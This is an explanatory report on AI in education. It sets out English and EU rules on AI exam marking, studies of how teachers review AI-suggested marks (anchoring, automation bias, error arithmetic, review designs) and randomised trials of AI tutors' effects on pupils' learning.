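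Universities award their own degrees, so Ofqual's rule doesn't apply to their marking. Jisc, which supports their digital systems, began a year-long pilot of AI marking tools at ten institutions in autumn 2025. Its organisers told Times Higher Education that they did not aim to replace academics, though some staff were worried (*AI marking trial 'not looking to replace humans'*, 2026).

Exam boards would have another reason to keep human examiners even if AI marked well. Many examiners are practising teachers, who bring what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. Williamson fears that a board that stopped hiring them would lose their expertise and the people it would need if the AI failed.

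### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, allows AI to mark exams but attaches duties to its use. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to decide admission to a school or university, evaluate what people have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. The reason given in the preamble is that such systems can shape the course of a person's education and working life, and badly designed ones can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

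The Act's rules on evaluating learning cover final exams and also systems whose results steer a pupil's further learning, so a tutoring program that tests pupils and assigns their next lessons may qualify. The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow or preparatory task. The preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's past grading for inconsistencies. This is close to what AQA planned, so English and European rules both favour using AI to check human markers rather than replace them. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals.

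The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. The school or exam authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell pupils that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act does not require a person to read every essay, so a state could probably run something like the Texas system lawfully if its monitoring was good enough.

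These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date for AI systems used in education to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

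Even then, a system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private college could therefore buy an essay-marking system in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties, as long as the supplier didn't significantly change its design.

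The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The 2026 amendment kept the August 2026 start date for this right but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether a pupil can use the right before December 2027.

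### The SCHUFA ruling

Older European law already limits automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are explicit consent, contracts that require such a decision, and national laws that authorise it with safeguards. Where consent or a contract is the basis, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In 2017, in a case brought by trainee accountant Peter Nowak, the EU Court of Justice ruled that exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data, so the GDPR applies to exams.

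An organisation might hope to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. The court ruled on a case of this kind on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been turned down for a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it refused to give details. SCHUFA argued that only the bank made a decision.

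The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. Had the court ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to answer for the calculation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA could have said that the decision was the bank's.

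In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. For an essay, that could mean telling a pupil that a developed counter-argument would have raised her mark from 11 to 14. An examiner can find this out by changing the essay and running the system again, so a black box is less of an obstacle here than Ofqual suggests.

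### A teacher who accepts every mark

Suppose an AI marks 500 final-year essays at a school in the EU, and the marks help decide who goes to university. If a teacher just clicks "approve" on every essay, the teacher's judgment has no effect on the marks.

European data protection authorities had said before SCHUFA that Article 22 still applies to a decision when human involvement is only token. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A teacher who never opens the essays fails this test. SCHUFA suggests that Article 22 would also apply because the teacher drew strongly on the AI's mark, which made that mark the decision. Williamson cites a similar view from the legal scholar Eric Tjong Tjin Tai, who regards the AI as the decision-maker whenever a person approves its output without checking it.

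Several points remain unsettled. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas a school may run the marking software itself. The court also didn't say how strongly someone must draw on a score. A record of 500 approvals doesn't show whether the teacher read the essays, so a court would need other evidence, such as whether the teacher had marked any essays before seeing the AI's scores. The effect must also be significant. A grade that decides a university place very likely has a significant effect and a homework mark probably doesn't, but a mark that moves a pupil into a lower set could be argued either way.

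Ofqual's 2020 formula shows how much can depend on the word "solely". Ofqual maintained at the time that it had made no automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. Teachers had ranked every pupil, but in a large school nobody could look at the formula's result and decide that a particular pupil deserved better. The government withdrew the grades before any court ruled on the question. The SCHUFA ruling came after Britain left the EU and doesn't bind British courts. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is now whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement", a phrase judges have yet to interpret for exams.

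### Barring an arrangement or setting conditions for it

European law also has a qualified ban, in Article 22, so it differs less from England's rules than the AI Act alone does. The table applies both sets of rules to an important exam. Its less certain entries are interpretations that no court or regulator has confirmed.

| Arrangement | Ofqual's rule | EU law once the AI Act's duties apply |
|---|---|---|
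| AI marks alone | Breaks the rule | High-risk duties, and needs an exception to Article 22 |
| AI marks and a person approves without reading | Unclear; breaks the rule if AI counts as the "primary marker" | High-risk duties, and probably needs an exception to Article 22 |
| A person and an AI mark separately and both marks count | Probably complies, since AI is not the sole marker | High-risk duties, but probably outside Article 22 |
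| A person marks and an AI looks for anomalies | Complies, and Ofqual encourages it | Probably exempt from the high-risk duties |

A ban is easy to understand and enforce, since an inspector need only ask who marked the paper. It also protects pupils while the evidence on AI marking is poor. But it ignores the quality of the marking. It would exclude an AI that had beaten human examiners in every test, and it leaves the board's other checks to catch human examiners who mark carelessly.

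Duties can adapt as AI improves, and they cover arrangements that a ban on sole marking misses, such as an AI mark that counts for half. But they depend on schools and suppliers carrying them out properly, and on a regulator able to tell whether they have. England's two-line rule has been in force since at least 2023, while the EU is still waiting for standards.

For important exams, the ban seems the better rule for now, mainly because Ofqual can lift it one subject at a time as evidence arrives. Short factual answers would be a sensible place to start lifting it. However, the ban needs a firmer definition of a human marker. Exam boards already slip seeds into examiners' work, and they could test people who approve AI marks in the same way, by including some marks that are deliberately wrong. Anyone who approved too many of these would not count as a human marker.

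## What happens when people check AI judgments

Human reviewers improve an AI's marks only if they correct enough wrong ones without spoiling many right ones. European law relies on human overseers to notice when an AI system is wrong. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist at the university, describes the usual reassurance as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work".

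### Teachers who see a mark first

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five parts were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the 5 and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

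| Suggested mark | Correct mark | Average error, "colleague" | Average error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who kept the 5 would have been off by three points. On average, teachers removed about half of the error when the suggestion was too harsh and a little over a third when it was too lenient. These averages don't show how many teachers caught the mistake. If every teacher had either fully corrected the mark or left it alone, about half would have caught the overly harsh suggestion.

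Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them. The AI label added 0.30 points, or 22%, to the average error after adjustment for differences between teachers. Lane and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who screened start-ups. When teachers checked lenient marks, the label made no clear difference.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI seem competent. Their evidence is weak, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether it was harsh or lenient, and they gave those ratings after marking. The teachers were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, averaging −1.0 on a willingness scale from −5 to +5.

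The task was easier than real marking because the list revealed the correct mark. But no pupil's result depended on the answer, so teachers had less reason to take care.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested the wrong label, tutors who saw only the label answered incorrectly 66% of the time, and crowdworkers 76%. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on those questions, so the AI's advice must have caused some of the errors.

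A machine can also influence a mark without suggesting one. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with an invented report from an AI detector, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The estimate was either 7% or 87%, and in half the cases four ordinary sentences appeared in red. Teachers saw the report before they read the paper.

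| AI content reported | Average score without red text | Average score with red text |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

A teacher who suspects that a student didn't write a paper has a reason to lower the mark for originality, but not the mark for logical structure, because an argument is no less logical if AI may have written it. Yet without any red text, the higher figure also lowered ratings for logical structure from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7. Only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detector, so more experienced users might react less strongly.

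In a small pilot reported in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays by Chinese pupils. They then saw the AI's marks, explanations and confidence, and could revise their own marks. The researchers used quadratic weighted kappa to measure how closely everyone's marks agreed with those that experienced teachers had originally given.

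| Who marked | Alone | After seeing the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI | 0.73 | – |

The AI helped the trainees, but they still did worse than the AI alone. The experienced teachers did better than the AI after seeing its marks, though their improvement could have been due to chance. The comparison favoured the AI because it had learned from other marks in the same collection.

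### Anchoring and automation bias

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees, whatever its source. A marker who first sees a score of 5 may read the whole essay carefully and still give a score too close to 5. Automation bias, by contrast, is a lack of checking, and it doesn't require a number. The Wimbledon umpire had no number to anchor on, but he still seems to have relied on the absence of a call from the system.

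The Greek experiment partly separates anchoring from the effect of the label. Every teacher saw the same suggested mark of 5, so anchoring alone can't explain the 0.3-point difference between the labels. When the harsh mark supposedly came from a colleague, teachers were still off by about 1.4 points. Anchoring may explain most of that error, but the teachers' own marking habits can't be ruled out because no group marked the work without a suggestion.

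If most of that error is anchoring, schools should worry more about showing markers any score before they decide on their own than about whether the score is labelled as AI-generated. A human second marker who sees the first marker's score would have the same problem.

Two newer trials include the missing comparison group, teachers who grade without AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a comparison of no AI input, a suggested grade, and a suggested grade with an explanation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to split 3,000 teachers equally between no AI, an ordinary chatbot, and a chatbot set up to be either fair or harsh. The trial also varies the pupil's name on the script, so it could show whether AI help reduces teachers' biases. It was due to finish in July 2026.

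### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a more accurate machine after seeing it fail, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. If an AI gets 95% of marks right, someone who checks 50 scripts has a 92% chance of seeing at least one error. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time and ignores the AI from then on will make 15 errors per 100 scripts, where the AI would make five.

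*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* describes a study in which medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. When the teachers disagreed with the AI, they were right only 29.4% of the time. The researchers suspect overconfidence, but the disagreements were probably mostly on difficult questions, which anyone would get wrong more often. And because there were several categories, the teacher and the AI could both be wrong.

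Radiology offers indirect evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although a person and an AI looking at the same X-ray can both misread the same shadow. In the 2023 version, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to a person or to the AI, rarely to a person with AI help.

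The Greek teachers relied too much on bad advice, while the radiologists relied too little on AI advice. Telling all reviewers to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would fix one mistake but encourage the other, so reviewers need to know which particular marks to doubt.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

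People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If performances follow a bell curve, an average combined performance would fall below about 59% of the better performer's results alone. This second comparison slightly favors the better performer, because it was picked after the results were known and its score therefore includes some good luck.

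The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
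| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. For example, people who know birds can see when the AI has misidentified one, but people who can barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones have little basis for overruling it.

On tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to perform better on tasks that involved creating something (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could have been due to chance. Giving a mark is closer to choosing and writing feedback is closer to creating, so a teacher may benefit more from an AI's draft comments than from its marks.

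More recent research covers generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The loss is larger than in the earlier review, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't prove that combinations have become worse. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the AI agents' work.

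The new review gives less support to the hope that skilled people gain from AI help. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than the person, but showed no such advantage when the person was stronger. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably weaker than those available in late 2026. As models improve, AI may outperform people on more marking tasks, as it did on the hotel reviews but not on the birds.

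### A reviewer who adds errors

Suppose an AI marks 1,000 scripts and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong marks (15) but also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct ones (19), so 54 scripts end up with the wrong mark.

| | Wrong marks |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer removes (30% of 50) | −15 |
| Errors the reviewer adds (2% of 950) | +19 |
| After review | 54 |

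The reviewer changed 34 marks, which looks conscientious. An inspector who counted changes would rate the reviewer above a colleague who approved everything, even though the colleague would have left four fewer marking errors.

Let *e* be the share of marks the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of wrong marks that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right marks that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

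*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*).

In the example, *f* would have to be below about 1.6%. The same reviewer would be useful with a worse AI. If the AI got 200 of the 1,000 marks wrong, the reviewer would remove 60 errors and add 16. If it got only ten wrong, the reviewer would remove three and add about 20. So if a school improves its AI but keeps the same review process, reviews that used to reduce errors can start to increase them.

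The size of the errors matters too. If the 15 errors the reviewer removed were each off by four marks, and the 19 new ones were each off by one, the review removed 60 marks of error and added 19. Most schools would accept that result, because a pupil who gets a zero for a good essay suffers much more than one who loses a single mark.

### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green (2021), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that rules requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. He cites evidence that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these rules require. The rules still make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When it harms someone, the agency that uses it and the company that sold it can avoid responsibility, because a person was supposed to be checking.

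The teacher with 500 AI-marked essays to approve could end up in this position. With one afternoon for the job, the teacher would have about 30 seconds per essay. If a pupil then misses a university place because of a wrong mark, the school and the supplier can both point out that the teacher approved it. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green describing similar time pressure on the people who oversee an algorithm at Google, who "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

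Green would place the duty on institutions instead. Before an agency could use an algorithm, it would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that case through a democratic process.

Even inattentive reviewers can catch a fault that affects many people. In Lowell, a teacher who noticed a few odd scores exposed a problem with 1,400 essays. If 140 people each see one faulty mark and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing it, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them will. That person must also report the fault, and someone must investigate. Removing reviewers because they miss most individual errors would remove this protection.

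This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't fully answer Green. The pupil with an isolated wrong mark still has only that 5% chance, and the rule may have led her to expect a proper check. It also doesn't justify requiring reviewers without testing them. Green seems right to demand evidence beforehand for important exams, though a public vote on every classroom marking tool would be excessive.

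### Five ways to organise the checking

Williamson warns that human review can cancel the efficiency gains from AI marking. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* reports on a Jisc pilot that required people to oversee all AI marking. The pilot's first results, published in May 2026, suggested that marking this way might save academics no time. By contrast, *AI augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* reports that AI support reduced the time people spent marking teachers' portfolios, and the markers could still override its suggestions. Portfolios take a long time to read, so an AI that finds the relevant evidence may save more time there than on a short essay.

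The table assumes that a person needs six minutes to mark a script and two minutes to write a reason.

| Design | Human time per 1,000 scripts | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| People mark every script before seeing the AI's mark | 100 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | Any on which the person and the AI differ |
| People mark the 10% the AI is least sure of | 10 hours | Those the AI was unsure about |
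| People mark a random 5% | 5 hours | Mainly widespread faults |
| Managers plant 40 wrong marks among those under review | 4 hours, plus preparation and the review itself | The reviewer's, not the AI's |
| Reviewers give a written reason for every mark | 33 hours, plus the review itself | Possibly those that a careless reviewer would approve |

When people mark before seeing the AI's mark, it can't influence their first judgment. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long experiment in which teaching assistants received an AI draft of their feedback only after they had finished grading. The experiment tested whether they gave more feedback, so it doesn't show how much this order improved their grading. Xiao and colleagues also had people mark first, but then let them revise their marks, so the AI's mark could still influence the final ones. An exam board could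 avoid this by keeping the first mark and sending large disagreements to another person. Neither study compared seeing the AI's mark before and after marking, and a board would need that comparison to decide whether marking first is worth the extra hours.

Reviewing only uncertain cases takes much less work and can improve the results. Suppose the 100 scripts that the AI is least sure of contain 25 of its 50 errors. The reviewer from the earlier example would correct seven or eight of them and spoil one or two good marks, for a net gain of about six, compared with a net loss of four from reviewing all 1,000. Xiao and colleagues' pilot gives this approach some support. On essays where the AI had low confidence, agreement with the original marks was 0.68 for experienced teachers and 0.57 for trainees with the AI's help, compared with 0.55 for the AI's more detailed second attempt. However,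 the other 25 errors would stand. Williamson notes that an AI's stated confidence doesn't necessarily reflect its accuracy, so a school should check how many errors fall outside the uncertain group before relying on this approach.

A random audit can find confident errors, but it is too small to correct many of them. It is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong, and this works better for a state than for a school because a state can check more scripts. If an AI has a 5% error rate, a sample of 50 scripts has an 8% chance of containing no errors. With 1,000 scripts, the estimate would normally be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. The auditors should mark without seeing the AI's score, or it will influence their marks and they will miss some of its errors.

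Managers can test reviewers by planting errors, much as seeds are used to test examiners in England. The Greek experiment was in effect a test with one planted error per teacher. A few planted errors are not enough to judge one person. Even with ten, a reviewer who usually catches 30% has a 15% chance of catching at least five. The test also needs correct marks, to identify reviewers who catch every planted error by changing every mark. Managers must remove the planted marks before results go out.

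Requiring written reasons could make reviewers read the work. But if reviewers have to explain only the marks they change, approving a mark takes less effort than changing it, so they may correct fewer errors. Asking for a reason for every mark avoids this, though a hurried reviewer can paste in the AI's own explanation. Asking for reasons on a random tenth of scripts, without telling reviewers in advance which ones, would take less time. The marking experiments described here didn't test random audits or written reasons, so the case for them is based on reasoning and arithmetic.

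Warning reviewers takes almost no effort, and there is some evidence that it helps. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had heard that the AI could make mistakes reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. But noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than finding the particular scripts it got wrong, so a warning doesn't replace the other checks.

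### Do assessors lose their skill?

Someone who marks an essay has to compare it with the criteria and decide what it deserves, while someone who approves an AI's mark only has to decide whether it looks reasonable. After a few years of approving, assessors might be worse at marking from scratch, which would also make them worse reviewers. New assessors might never learn to mark. Williamson's worry about lost expertise is therefore plausible, but it is not evidence that assessors lose skill.

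In Xiao and colleagues' study, trainees marked essays better after seeing the AI's output, but the researchers didn't then test them on new essays without it. It's therefore unclear whether the trainees learned from the explanations or merely copied the marks. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the studies in their 2026 review likewise don't establish how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run.

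Evidence from fields other than marking is indirect. In the experiment on warnings, participants absorbed the AI's bias, but less so when they were warned. If assessors also absorb an AI's bias, they could not only lose practice but also learn its mistakes and become less likely to notice them. But the participants were classifying samples in a short experiment, and experienced examiners may hold on to their own standards better.

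*Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024) raises the question of whether teachers who hand over grading to AI will still notice that a class hasn't understood something and change their lessons. A teacher who reads 30 essays may find that 20 pupils have confused the same two ideas. A list of 30 marks wouldn't show this, and an AI could report the confusion only if it detected it.

An exam board could measure whether assessors lose skill when they use AI. Before introducing AI, it could have all its assessors mark the same set of scripts unaided, then choose at random which of them would use AI and which would keep marking without it. Repeating the unaided test each year would show whether the assessors who used AI fell behind the others.

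## AI tutors in schools: better practice and what pupils learn

A test taken without AI can show whether pupils have learned from an AI tutor, just as it can show whether examiners have lost skill. In some careful trials, pupils with AI tutors did much better in practice but no better in exams.

### Why good practice doesn't prove learning

Suppose one pupil asks a chatbot for each next step and gets ten equations right, while a classmate with a textbook makes several false starts and gets four right. The classmate may well do better in the following week's test, because he has practised finding the next step himself.

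Psychologists use the term *desirable difficulties* for challenges that make studying less fluent but help people remember more in the long run. Barcaui (2025) gives examples such as recalling material from memory and producing an answer oneself. A tutor that answers every question immediately leaves the pupil little to recall or produce. But some difficulties teach nothing, such as when a pupil who has misunderstood minus signs spends half an hour getting every exercise wrong.

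It is hard to judge whether an AI tutor's help was useful from the help alone. Pupils need to be tested without the tutor, using new questions and a comparison group. The test should preferably come some time after the lesson, because a pupil can repeat a method soon after seeing it and forget it within days.

### A plain chatbot and a tutor that gave hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a mathematics topic. Pupils then practised on a set of exercises and took a closed-book exam in which each question resembled one of the exercises.

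The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only textbooks and notes. The second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to ask for the pupil's own work, start with small hints and never give the full solution. Teachers also gave it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

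| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores. The margin of error for its effect on the exam is about 2.5 points either way, so GPT Tutor may have slightly helped or harmed pupils.

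GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, so it could have harmed pupils by teaching them wrong methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, found no evidence that the model's errors of logic carried over to the matching exam questions. Pupils were probably copying its answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and during practice the model's arithmetic slips lowered their scores about as much as its errors of logic did, although the slips should have been easier to spot. A more accurate model might therefore not have helped them learn, because they could still have copied its answers.

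Pupils didn't notice the harm. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it. Learners who over-rely on a chatbot may therefore see no reason to change how they use it.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial shows what pupils learned in each session but not how much they remembered a month later. Practice scores also counted towards pupils' final grades, which gave them a reason to get the right answer by any means.

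### Why Harvard students gained

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues found a large benefit from an AI tutor in a Harvard physics course. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. One group had the first lesson in class while the other worked through it at home with the AI tutor, and the groups swapped for the second. Because every student learned both ways, a difference in ability between the groups could not easily explain the result.

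Students averaged 4.4 on the test after an AI lesson and 3.6 after a class. The researchers reported that students gained about twice as much from the AI lessons, which implies a starting average of around 2.8.

According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the Harvard tutor had the correct solutions, gave students one step at a time and encouraged them to try for themselves. GPT Tutor in Turkey worked in much the same way. These features probably explain why GPT Tutor didn't harm learning as GPT Base did, but they can't explain why Harvard students gained and pupils with GPT Tutor did not.

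Differences between the comparison groups probably explain more. In Turkey, a teacher had already taught everyone the topic, and the AI changed only the practice that followed. At Harvard, the AI introduced the topic, and the comparison group took a class where students couldn't set their own pace. An AI tutor may be good at explaining surface tension for the first time but add little when students practise problems about it. Kestin told KQED that the tutor showed promise as a homework assistant for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

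Harvard undergraduates are also unusually good at studying, and staff supervised their AI sessions over Zoom. Both trials tested students immediately, so the timing of the tests can't explain the different results, and neither trial shows whether the effects lasted.

### AI suggestions for human tutors

Schools can also keep a human tutor and have AI suggest what to say. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* with a company whose tutors teach mathematics by text chat. Tutors who pressed a button saw three suggested replies, which they could edit, replace or ignore.

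Pupils met different tutors from one session to the next, so the researchers randomly chose which tutors got the tool. The 783 tutors, 388 of whom had the tool, taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 in the southern United States. All the pupils had scored below grade level. To move on to the next lesson, a pupil had to pass a short test called an exit ticket. Pupils passed it in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the tool and 62% of sessions with the other tutors.

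Many tutors with the tool rarely used it. Having it raised the pass rate by four percentage points, while Wang and colleagues estimate that using it in a session raised the rate by 14. This implies that tutors used it in roughly three sessions out of ten. The researchers counted clicks, which can't show how often tutors changed the suggested words. Some tutors said in interviews that the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupils and needed simplifying.

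The tool seems to have improved the teaching. Tutors who had it asked pupils to explain their thinking about 10% more often, while the other tutors gave more generic encouragement. But pupils took the exit tickets during the tutoring session, and the trial found no significant gain in mathematics scores at the end of the year. The trial was poorly suited to detecting such a gain because it lasted about seven weeks and most pupils alternated between tutors with and without the tool.

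### AI messages that a tutor approves

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The trial randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a prewritten hint when they got a question wrong, and 74 to have a text chat with a tutor. It then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. LearnLM drafted each message in its chats, and a human tutor had to approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

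| Pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM and human tutor | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| On any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| On the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

The first question of the next unit is the best test of learning here, because pupils answered it before getting any help. Those who had just worked with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had worked with a human tutor alone. The trial report calls this a clear advantage, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that LearnLM with a human tutor was at least about as good as a human tutor alone.

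The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They changed only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to remove or replace an emoji. About 44% of their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. About 20% changed the tone. The trial report's count of five factual errors comes from a review of the messages tutors had changed, so it would exclude any errors in drafts they sent unchanged.

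Tutors may have approved so many messages because the drafts were good or because they weren't checking carefully, as sometimes happens when people approve AI marks. They changed a quarter of the drafts, so they were reading at least some of them. But the trial had no group that received LearnLM's messages without human approval, so it can't show whether the tutors' edits helped anyone learn. A school would need that comparison before deciding whether to keep paying for the tutors.

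### What the newer and longer trials found

Unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among those who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, and the more interested ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

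In other studies too, AI helped students with assignments more than it helped them learn. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which 75 students, chosen at random, got an AI system earlier than the other 78. They scored 2.6 points higher on homework while only they had it. On the midterm exam, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could be due to chance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, and linked generative AI to less study time and less learning. The study wasn't an experiment, so other changes over the same years may have contributed.

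Longer trials have found gains when AI was part of a planned course. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 770 high-school students in Taipei spent five months learning to program in Python. All of them had the same chatbot, but the researchers randomised how the platform chose their exercises. Students whose exercises adapted to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a final exam without AI than those who followed a fixed order, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

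Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger effect from a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the 48 classes used Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. They set the aims, wrote starting questions, had pupils work with Gemini in pairs and then led a class discussion. These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an independent test, though the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial can't separate Gemini's effect from those of the lesson plan, the shared devices or the work in pairs.

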